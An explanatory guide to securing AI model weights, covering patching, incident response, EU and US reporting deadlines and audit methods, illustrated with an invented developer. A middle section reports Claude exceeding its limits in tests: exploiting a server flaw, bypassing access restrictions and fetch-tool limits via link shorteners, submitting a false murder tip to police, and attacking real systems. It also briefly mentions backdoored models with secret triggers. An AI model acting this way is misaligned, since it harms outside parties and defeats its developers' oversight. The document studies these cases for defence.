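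SI-2 requires a company to test updates for side effects before installing them, which uses up some of the time available before the deadline. On a training cluster, engineers also worry about stopping the run. The direct cost of a stop is often small compared with the value of the weights. If Fernhill's 4,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, a six-hour stop wastes $48,000. The greater danger is that a new driver makes the run slower, subtly changes its results or prevents it from restarting.

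When an urgent flaw appears, Fernhill first blocks the route to it, usually within hours. It then installs the fix on 40 of its servers and runs a short training job on them. If the results match those from before the update, Fernhill installs the fix on the remaining servers in groups, starting when the current training run next saves a checkpoint. It keeps the old version ready in case it has to reverse the update. The head of training can postpone a fix only if the head of security agrees, and the exception expires after 14 days.

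Updates can also break monitoring, as the renamed log field did. SC-7(10), the NIST control against exfiltration, requires a company to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. Fernhill runs one after every major update. An engineer tries to copy a dummy checkpoint out of the cluster, and the update counts as finished only if the speed limit holds and the alert reaches the person on duty.

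## Handling incidents and meeting the reporting deadlines

When monitoring detects a problem, a developer has to work out what happened, limit the damage, repair its systems and inform the authorities specified by law. The standards distinguish an event, which is anything that might matter for security (such as a single failed login), from an incident, which has done harm or could do so (such as a stolen checkpoint).

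### What the standards require

| Stage | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | NIST SP 800-53 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Define processes, roles and responsibilities (5.24) | Write a response plan (IR-8); train staff (IR-2); test the response (IR-3) | Have a defined response programme (CC7.4) |
| Reports from staff | Give staff a channel for reporting events (6.8) | Require staff to report suspected incidents within a set time (IR-6) | No separate criterion |
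| Triage | Assess events and decide which are incidents (5.25) | Analyse incidents (IR-4); track and document them (IR-5) | Evaluate whether events have caused or could cause a failure to meet objectives (CC7.3) |
| Containment | Respond according to documented procedures (5.26) | Contain the incident and remove its cause (IR-4) | Contain, remediate and communicate (CC7.4) |
| Evidence | Identify, collect and preserve it (5.28) | Analyse what the attacker left behind (IR-4(12), optional) | No separate criterion |
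| Recovery | Part of the response (5.26) | Restore the system (IR-4) | Carry out recovery activities (CC7.5) |
| Lessons | Use what the company learned to improve its controls (5.27) | Feed lessons into procedures, training and tests (IR-4) | Part of recovery (CC7.5) |

The stages of incident handling are much the same in all three frameworks. Unlike the other two, SOC 2 defines an incident by the company's objectives, so a theft of model weights clearly counts only if protecting the weights is one of those objectives.

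None of ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53 and SOC 2 sets a deadline for reporting an incident to an authority. Control IR-6 in SP 800-53 has one blank for how quickly staff must report a suspected incident internally and another for the authorities that the company then informs. Fernhill, the invented developer, enters "one hour" in the first blank. Its lawyers fill in the second based on the laws that apply to the company.

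### Preparing for an incident

Fernhill's plan mainly specifies who can take which actions without asking for approval. The engineer on duty can cut any outside connection immediately. Only the head of security or a named deputy can decide to stop a training run, and one of them is always on call. Without these rules, the engineer would probably spend the first hour of a night-time incident looking for someone senior enough to decide.

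The response team also needs a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the company's sign-in system, because an intruder who controls that system can read the team's messages. Fernhill keeps a separate set of phones and accounts for this. Its contract with the data-centre host requires the host to preserve door records and camera footage on request, because the host might otherwise delete them on its normal schedule.

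The team rehearses its incident response twice a year. In one exercise, staff receive a report of stolen model weights at 3 a.m. and have to write a first notice to the authorities before the next night.

### Sorting events from incidents

The engineer on duty first checks whether the problem looks like theft, tampering or an outage, and whether an intruder still has access. The answers can change within hours, so Fernhill records each decision and the reason for it.

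Under Fernhill's procedure, engineers copy a suspect server's memory and logs before they repair or restart it. Engineers instinctively restart machines that misbehave, but restarting erases the memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. If the server holds weights, the copy does too, so Fernhill stores it under the same restrictions as a checkpoint.

### Whether to halt a training run

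Fernhill's 4,000 accelerators cost $8,000 an hour. The cluster saves a checkpoint every four hours, so an unplanned stop also discards an average of two hours of work, worth $16,000. Fernhill can afford one such stop, but stopping the run for every alarm could prevent the team from finishing training.

Fernhill often doesn't need to halt a training run to prevent theft, because training doesn't need an internet connection. It can cut the cluster off from the outside and let the machines continue. Watching an intruder for a few days to learn every route they use, as some security teams prefer, is too risky when the intruder could send out a compressed copy of the model over a fast connection in minutes.

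Fernhill does halt the run when it finds signs of tampering, or when the intruder has reached the management plane. If someone has altered the code, data or firmware, each further hour of the run costs $8,000 and may produce a model that Fernhill has to throw away. Any program the intruder planted will also keep working after the connection ends.

NIST's optional enhancement IR-4(5) lets a system disable itself when it detects violations the company has specified. Fernhill uses it for the outside connection but not for the run, because a false alarm would idle the whole cluster and an attacker who learned what triggers it could cause an outage at will.

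### Checking a checkpoint for tampering

When the cluster saves a checkpoint, Fernhill computes its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes. Fernhill signs the hash and stores it on a system that the cluster's administrators can't edit. After an incident, engineers compute the hash again. If it matches the stored hash, nobody has altered the file since the cluster saved it.

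The hash cannot reveal changes made before it was recorded. If an intruder poisoned the training data or edited the training code, the cluster would save a damaged model and record a valid hash for it.

Fernhill can look for such changes by replaying part of the run. It starts from an older checkpoint it trusts, trains up to the next checkpoint using verified copies of the code and data, and compares the result with the checkpoint saved in the original run. The two may differ slightly even when nobody has interfered, because accelerators can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Each four-hour replay costs $32,000.

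Testing the model's answers takes less effort but is less reliable, because an attacker can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a secret phrase that the testers don't know.

Suppose the logs show that an intruder was able to change training code for ten days, during which the cluster saved 60 checkpoints. Replaying every interval would cost $1.92 million, the same as repeating ten days of training, and would leave engineers arguing about small differences. Fernhill may as well go back to the last checkpoint from before the intrusion and train again. To do that, it needs to know when the intruder first got in, which is another reason to keep logs for a long time.

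### Recovering and learning from an incident

Fernhill reinstalls the affected servers, checks their firmware, replaces every credential the intruder could have seen and restarts from a trusted checkpoint. These steps deal with tampering, but they can't undo the theft of model weights. Unlike a stolen password, stolen weights can't be changed without training a different model.

Fernhill can ask websites to remove copies of the weights, and it can watch for services that appear to run its model. It should also assume that the thief will study the stolen copy for ways around the safety filters of the live API, which uses the same weights. Its own testers therefore attack the filters with full access to the weights, which the thief also has.

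The review after an incident has to lead to a change in a control, with an owner and a due date. An auditor can't test a finding such as "staff should be more careful", and such a finding rarely changes anything.

### When the model causes the event

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes incidents that, unlike those discussed so far, involved no intruder. During tests and internal work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

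On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account of an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. It had been making up and performing example tasks on random web pages when it reached a page about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam, and the police did not pass it on to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

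Whether the false tip was a security incident depends on the definition:

- NIST's definition covers anything that harms or endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, and also violations of security or acceptable-use policies. The tip put false information into police records, but a company's response team normally looks after its own systems. Whether Claude violated a policy is debatable, since its instructions allowed forms.
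- ISO/IEC 27002, the guidance that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001, defines an incident as events that can harm the organisation's assets or compromise its operations. Anthropic lost no data and its services kept running, so only damage to its reputation would count.
- For SOC 2, the answer depends on the company's objectives, which mostly concern customers. The police department was not a customer in this test.
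- The NIS2 Directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, according to Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025), an annotated copy of the law. It doesn't require an attacker. An invented witness account is arguably a failure of authenticity, but the duty to report applies only to significant incidents.

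The link-shortening trick probably harmed nobody, but it fits these definitions better because Claude bypassed a safeguard in the developer's own tool. Response teams that apply the definitions mechanically could therefore open a case for the shortened links but not for the false murder tip.

The incident clauses alone would probably not have caught the tip in July. Control 6.8 depends on a staff member noticing something, and no one was watching. Control 5.25 and criterion CC7.3 apply only once someone has an event to assess. NIST's insider threat enhancement, IR-4(6), suits a model that misuses legitimate access, but it isn't in any of NIST's baselines, and it also depends on someone already suspecting something.

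The monitoring clauses were more likely to help. A company could meet 8.16, SI-4 or CC7.2 with a rule that alerts someone whenever a test agent sends information to an outside website. But a team focused on theft will watch for large transfers rather than a few sentences typed into a form.

Legal deadlines would not have helped either, because reporting periods generally begin when a company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic learned of the tip 72 days after it was made and published its report 11 days later.

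Anthropic considers these events much less severe than those it had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude attacked real systems during security exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. The standards handle these cases more easily because the misconfiguration was a failed control whatever the model did next. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called another event caused by a model a "significant security incident".

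The fourth case dated from January, and Anthropic missed it when it first searched its records, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. A developer that discovers one such case should search its old logs for others, and repeat the search when it learns what to look for.

Anthropic has since changed its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, the company also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

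Fernhill expands its definition of an incident to include "any action by a model or agent that affects an outside system without permission or gets around a restriction". Test agents now need approval before they submit a form, and someone reviews their outgoing requests every working day.

### The legal deadlines

Four sets of rules matter most to a large AI developer that sells in the EU and the United States. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide published by the AI evaluator METR, summarises both the code and California's SB 53.

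| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | A significant incident, such as one that causes severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | The national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or competent authority | 24 hours: early warning, including any suspicion of a malicious act or cross-border effects. 72 hours: first assessment of severity and impact. One month after that notification: cause, impact and countermeasures |
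| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerabilities | A flaw in the manufacturer's product that attackers are actively exploiting | The coordinating CSIRT and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through one platform | 24 hours: early warning. 72 hours: the product, the flaw and any countermeasures. 14 days after a fix or workaround is available: final report |
| Cyber Resilience Act, incidents | A severe incident affecting the security of the product | As above | 24 hours: early warning. 72 hours: nature of the incident and first assessment. One month after that notification: final report |
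| EU code for general-purpose AI, Measure 9.3 | A serious incident involving the model | The European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm. Reports cover the chain of events, root cause and corrective measures, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
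| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to weights, or a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

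The reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, although most of the law's other requirements start in December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they continue even after the manufacturer stops supporting a product.

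Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the 24-hour reporting period starts when a manufacturer becomes "aware", which the Commission has explained means that an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). An unexamined alert therefore doesn't start the 24 hours. Fines for breaking the law can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

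SB 53's category for deceptive models excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. The false tip would not have qualified under SB 53 anyway, because nobody was hurt and Claude did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

If an incident exposes personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately requires the company to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Customer contracts and FedRAMP may add other deadlines.

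Article 30 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), the official text of NIS2, also lets companies report incidents, threats and near misses voluntarily, and doing so must not create new obligations for them. This option suits an event such as the false tip, where the definitions don't make clear whether a report is required. The directive lets the authorities, after consulting the company, inform the public about a significant incident or require the company to do so.

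### The EU's single reporting point is not yet law

The Commission has proposed one EU portal for all these reports in its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the idea as "report once, share many". The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that, for NIS2, the portal would have changed where companies send their reports but not the triggers, contents or deadlines.

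Several governments objected to a single portal for roughly that reason. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, cites a paper backed by the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France. The six governments argued that a portal would not solve the underlying problem of laws requiring different things. They preferred to harmonise the rules and give companies a central source of information.

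The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position would replace the EU portal with one entry point in each country and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, and Parliament's talks have paused because its largest group is split, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation.

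For now, a developer has to report separately under each law. The Cyber Resilience Act's platform accepts only reports under that Act and is not the proposed portal.

### Stolen weights on a Monday morning

Suppose NIS2 covers Fernhill as a cloud provider, Fernhill has signed the EU code, and its models are large enough for SB 53. It also sells a desktop app that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act.

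On Monday 5 October 2026, an outside researcher sends Fernhill part of a file from a criminal forum. At 09:00, an engineer confirms that it matches the weights of the model behind the API. Fernhill learns from the logs that a thief used a stolen login on Friday evening to copy the weights while the fast connection to the API servers was open. It finds no sign that the thief altered anything, took customer data or exploited a flaw in the app.

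Two sets of deadlines start at 09:00.

| Latest time | What Fernhill sends | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 October, 09:00 | Early warning that it suspects a malicious act | NIS2 |
| Thursday 8 October, 09:00 | Notification with a first assessment of the theft | NIS2 |
| Saturday 10 October | First report to the AI Office | EU code |
| Saturday 7 November | Update, if the incident is still open | EU code |
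| Sunday 8 November | Final report, or a progress report if the incident is still open | NIS2 |
| 60 days after resolution | Final report | EU code |

The NIS2 deadlines apply because the theft is a significant incident. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which defines that term for cloud providers and some other digital companies, includes the theft of a company's trade secrets. Under the directive's general test, the theft's significance could have been disputed, since the API never stopped working and nobody yet knows what the theft will cost.

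The code explicitly lists stolen weights, so Fernhill has little to interpret. It is less obvious when such a theft is "resolved", because the thief still has the copy. Fernhill decides to count from the day it has both closed the thief's access and finished its investigation, and says so in its first report.

Three other deadlines don't start on Monday.

| Rule | Why it does not apply yet | What would start it |
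|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The thief used a stolen login and left the app alone | Discovering that the thief exploited a flaw in the app or tampered with one of its updates |
| SB 53 | The theft has not led to a death or an injury | Discovering that it has |
| GDPR | Fernhill has found no breach of personal data | Finding customers' prompts among the stolen files, or concluding that the weights themselves reveal personal data |

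Surprisingly, SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risk, doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model. Even its 24-hour rule for imminent danger covers only critical safety incidents, and on a literal reading a theft isn't one until somebody has been hurt. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so Fernhill has to report stolen weights if it promised to in its framework. Kodama and Chen note that a violation can cost up to $1 million.

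Reporting duties can also change during the week. Suppose engineers establish on Wednesday at 14:00 that the thief obtained the login through an unknown flaw in Fernhill's desktop app. Fernhill then has until Thursday at 14:00 to send an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act, five hours after its 72-hour NIS2 notification is due. If the flaw were in another company's software, that company would have to report it, and Fernhill should tell the company immediately.

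If Friday's transfer had set off an alarm and the engineer on duty had closed it, thinking the traffic was the planned delivery to the API servers, it would be harder to say when the reporting period began. Fernhill could argue that it became aware of the incident only on Monday. An authority might accept this but still ask why nobody compared the amount of data sent with the size of the model, which would have revealed the second copy that evening.

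## How auditors test the controls, and what they can miss

Unlike the authority in that example, which asks its question after a theft, auditors come on a schedule, usually once a year, and mostly examine records of past events. The company they audit normally pays them, so the value of their work depends on how they test and on who checks the auditors.

### ISO/IEC 27001: an audit in two stages

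In stage 1, auditors from the certification body check whether the company is ready for stage 2 by reading its documents, including its scope statement, risk assessment, Statement of Applicability and internal audit results. If Fernhill, the invented developer, has never audited itself, the auditors will tell it to do so before they continue.

In stage 2, usually some weeks later, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. An auditor might pick control 8.3 from the Statement of Applicability, ask the head of model training who can read checkpoints, and ask for the last two access reviews. The auditors record each failure as a nonconformity. A major one, such as a missing risk assessment for the training cluster, blocks the certificate until the company corrects it. For a minor one, such as a single late review, an acceptable plan to correct it is normally enough.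 Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

The yearly surveillance audits are shorter and cover only part of the ISMS. After three years the company needs a full renewal audit. A control tested in the first year may therefore not be tested again until the renewal, unless something goes wrong with it.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, supervises the certification body and can withdraw its accreditation. A certification body is not allowed to certify an ISMS that it helped to build. But anyone can produce a document that claims ISO 27001 certification, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark and search for the certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database. The certificate doesn't list the nonconformities that the auditors found, and customers rarely see the audit report.

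### SOC 2: tests over a period

A SOC 2 examination gives customers much more to read. Only a licensed accounting firm may perform one. AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that an examination offers the same level of assurance as a financial statement audit. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, in the same journal, says that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance". xAI and many other companies nevertheless call themselves SOC 2 compliant.

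For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges only the design of the controls. For a Type 2 report, which usually covers three to twelve months, the accountant also tests the controls. The accountant can ask staff about a control, watch someone carry it out, inspect the records it leaves, or repeat it and compare the results. Asking is the weakest of these methods, and the Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may rely on it too heavily.

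When a control didn't work as described, the accountant reports an exception. There is no pass mark. The accountant considers whether the exceptions mean that the company failed to meet a criterion, and then gives one of four opinions:

- **Unqualified:** the description is fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects.
- **Qualified:** the same, except for a problem that the opinion names.
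- **Adverse:** the problems are so serious and widespread that readers should not rely on the controls.
- **Disclaimer:** the accountant could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

A report with six exceptions can still carry an unqualified opinion if other controls covered the gaps.

The criteria behind these opinions may soon change. In late October 2026 the AICPA proposed the first substantial rewrite of the 2017 Trust Services Criteria. The draft adds criteria for resilience testing and data disposal and brings AI risk into many of the points of focus (Fitzgerald, 2026, *SOC 2 updates*). It would apply to examinations that begin on or after 31 December 2027. Comments are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The AICPA has also proposed new criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed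 Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

### Reading a SOC 2 report

Suppose a hospital wants to use Fernhill's API and obtains its 90-page Type 2 report. The hospital's security officer can learn a lot from just a few of those pages.

| What to check | What Fernhill's report contains | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Unqualified | Read on, because exceptions appear elsewhere |
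| Period | 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 | Ask what has changed since |
| Scope | The API and the training cluster; security and confidentiality | Check that the tests cover both systems and both categories |
| Exceptions | Two, in the table of tests | Judge whether they matter for the hospital's own data |
| Management's replies | A short promise to fix each exception | Ask for proof, since the accountant has not tested the replies |
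| Customer's duties | Keep API keys secret; remove users who leave | Assign each duty to someone at the hospital |

The thief copied Fernhill's weights on Friday 2 October, two days after the audit period ended. Before signing, an accountant asks management about important events after the period, but does not test the controls for those days. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from management that nothing important has changed.

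The most useful part of the report is the table that lists each control, how the accountant tested it and the result. The accountant inspected two of Fernhill's four quarterly reviews of checkpoint access and found that the one due in March took place in May. Two people who had changed teams kept their access in the meantime. Management replied that it had added a calendar reminder.

The security officer should check Fernhill's logs to see whether either of the two opened a checkpoint during those weeks. This matters more than the reminder. The officer should also ask about the two reviews that the accountant didn't inspect.

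A report without exceptions isn't necessarily better than one with some, because the company may have written controls that are easy to meet, or a careless accountant may have missed the exceptions. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security see findings as an opportunity to improve.

### NIST: examine, interview and test

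NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A, contains an assessment procedure for each control in the catalogue. NIST (2022) describes the procedures as a starting point that assessors can adapt. Each procedure divides a control into short statements for the assessor to check. When NIST redrafted the guide, it included in these statements any values the organisation sets for the control (NIST, 2021). For AC-2(12), the assessor therefore checks whether Fernhill looks for accounts that read more than one checkpoint a day.

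Assessors have three methods. *800-53a*, revolveruk30's online notes on the guide, describes them in detail. The last column applies the methods to Fernhill's checkpoint alert.

| Method | What the assessor does | At Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Studies documents, settings and records | Reads the alert rule and last year's alerts |
| Interview | Talks to the people involved | Asks the engineer on duty how they respond to an alert |
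| Test | Runs the control and compares the result with what should happen | Reads two checkpoints from a test account and waits for the alert |

An earlier upgrade had renamed a log field and silently broken this alert. Only the test would have revealed the fault, because an assessor who examined the rule would have found it well written, and the engineer would have truthfully said that alerts were rare.

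The guide lets assessors choose which methods to use for each control and how deep and broad each check should be (basic, focused or comprehensive). "Assessed against SP 800-53" can therefore mean that assessors read the policies or that they spent weeks on technical testing, and the assessment plan shows which.

A plan may also include a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. revolveruk30 lists what to define in advance, including the type of attacker to imitate and how much effort to spend. If testers spend a week imitating a casual outsider, the developer learns very little about whether its controls would stop a state intelligence service.

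The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". If the system's owner fixes a weakness before the final report, the assessor checks that control again. The remaining weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, with the steps to fix each one and a deadline. Fernhill's plan might include: "Five administrators can read weights in server memory. Move the weights to isolated enclaves by 30 June 2027."

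For a federal system, a senior official then reads the findings and the plan, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A system can therefore operate legitimately with known weaknesses, as long as a named person has accepted them. A private developer has to choose someone for this role. If it chooses the executive responsible for releasing the next model, that person has a strong reason to accept almost any risk rather than delay the release.

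FedRAMP's 20x route replaces much of the manual evidence with automated checks. OpenAI describes its 20x authorization in terms of automated validation and ongoing visibility into how the service runs. Checking every account daily with software to see whether it requires a hardware key is far better than inspecting a few accounts once a year. Software is less useful for judging whether a researcher needed access to a checkpoint, or whether the second approver read the request before approving it. If Fernhill connected the software only to its sign-in system, the checks would also miss the people who can reach the weights through backup storage.

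### What a sample of 25 can miss

Auditors usually test a sample when a control operates hundreds of times a year. Samples of 25 to 60 are common for frequent manual controls.

Suppose Fernhill granted access 1,000 times last year and 20 of those grants, or 2%, were faulty because nobody approved them. An auditor picks 25 grants at random. Each has about a 98% chance of being sound, so the auditor has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of finding nothing wrong.

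The table gives the chance of missing every faulty grant for other numbers of faults and larger samples.

| Faulty grants out of 1,000 | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% | 86% |
| 10 | 78% | 54% | 22% |
| 20 | 60% | 29% | 5% |
| 50 | 27% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 100 | 7% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Auditors would reply that a sample is meant to show whether a control generally works, and that even a small sample does this reasonably well. If Fernhill skipped approval for one grant in ten, a sample of 25 would very probably include at least one unapproved grant. For most office systems, a control that works 98% of the time may be good enough.

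Sampling is less reliable for protecting model weights because a thief needs only one faulty grant. If exactly one of the 1,000 grants gives an outsider access to checkpoints, a sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including it. The sample of 140 would take more than five times as long to test and would still have only a 14% chance.

A better approach is to inspect every grant that gives access to model weights, which at Fernhill means a few dozen a year, and sample the rest. If software blocks unapproved grants, the auditor can try to bypass the block and check that nobody changed its settings during the year.

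None of this helps if the list is incomplete, like the list of 14 names Fernhill once gave its auditor. Auditors are supposed to test whether a list is complete before they sample from it, and for an AI developer the hour spent on this test is probably the most valuable of the audit.

### The Delve allegations and the LiteLLM malware

The calculation assumes that the auditor tests the sample honestly. In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software, alleged that hundreds of companies had received SOC 2 reports without real testing. The customer's article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), relies mainly on draft reports from a leaked spreadsheet. It says the drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions when customers received them to fill in their details. It also says that more than a hundred reports in a row had identical content, and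 that when someone corrected the grammar of a sentence, the correction appeared in every later report.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. Templates could explain identical wording in a draft, but they explain less if the final reports were also identical, as DeepDelver says they were in the cases the article compares. It would be odd for so many different companies to produce the same test results. Still, the documents cannot show what an auditor did before signing, which is the main point in dispute.

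A careful reader could have noticed one of the alleged faults without any leak. One customer's report claimed to cover all five trust categories, but according to DeepDelver its table of tests covered only security. The price was another warning sign. The author describes an offer of $6,000 for SOC 2, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the penetration testers had received the whole sum, they would have earned $30 an hour.

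The dispute soon involved an AI supplier. LiteLLM makes software that gives developers one interface to more than 100 AI models, and its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its package. TechInformed reports that they were designed to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, which runs many computing clusters. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. A week later, people were downloading the package about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, there would be roughly 97,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although many would have been of older versions.

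The attackers got in through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. LiteLLM named three weaknesses that made the damage worse: a shared build environment, long-lived release credentials, and a setting that let the build use new versions of the scanner automatically. The malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed computers.

TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. A thorough auditor might have objected to the long-lived credentials, but none of the standards bans them outright, and no annual audit could have found a scanner that attackers had compromised only five days earlier, so we can't conclude that poor audits caused the breach. LiteLLM's reports were available only on request, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they covered the build system. The company has since announced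 that it will seek SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 again and is looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, *LiteLLM + Vanta*).

The damage may have spread to other AI suppliers. *The Mercor breach exposed Silicon Valley's fragile AI supply chain*, by the compliance vendor Strike Graph, links the compromise to a later breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. An extortion group claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and video interviews.

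Pawlicki defends SOC 2 by arguing that most examinations are sound and that a report without testing already breaks the rules. An accountant who signs such a report risks findings in peer review, in which other accountants check a firm's work, and an unlicensed person who signs one breaks state law. This is a fair answer to the charge that SOC 2 itself permits fabricated reports, but it is less reassuring about enforcement. A firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, and a firm that produces reports quickly can sign many in that time.

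The AICPA tightened these checks in May 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA advised reviewers to stop assuming that one SOC 2 file is enough. If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic, reviewers may select about five examinations from different partners and compare the reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are a sign that the firm did not follow professional standards.

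Contracts can also undermine an auditor's independence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about deals in which a software vendor limits their freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* points out that the audited company suffers when a report loses its credibility, even if it was the auditor who broke the rules.

Readers can check some of this themselves. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends looking up the audit firm's peer review status in the AICPA's public database and asking whether the firm has ties to a software vendor. Someone who receives reports from several suppliers can also compare two by the same auditor. If the reports list the same risks and test results for an AI developer and a payroll company, neither deserves much trust.

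### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

Even an honest audit shows only that a company ran its controls. It does not show whether companies that run them have fewer breaches, and the available figures on this are hard to interpret.

The UK government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for five basic types of control, make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without it. This is a simple comparison of two groups that may have differed from the start, since companies that already take security seriously are probably more likely to apply for a certificate.

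An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of 1,000 companies are careful and each have a 2% chance of a breach each year, while the other half are careless and each have a 10% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones get a certificate, and that the certificate itself has no effect on the chance of a breach.

| Group | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
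|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Not certified | 100 | 400 | 42 | 8.4% |

Certified companies would have 57% fewer breaches, and every one of those avoided breaches would be due to who applied.

Certification can also attract less trustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, used an independent service's safety ratings to compare websites that held a well-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, with websites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman attributed this to the seal being easy to get and most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. Cheap, fast SOC 2 reports could have the same effect.

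Neither comparison concerns ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Researchers could study either one by following companies before and after certification, alongside similar companies that applied later. They would need a reliable count of breaches, which is hard to get because a company that improves its monitoring will notice intrusions it used to miss, so its recorded breaches could rise in the year after certification even as its security improved. For SOC 2, they would also have to find out which companies hold a report, since there is no complete public register.

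## Protecting model weights beyond the certified baseline

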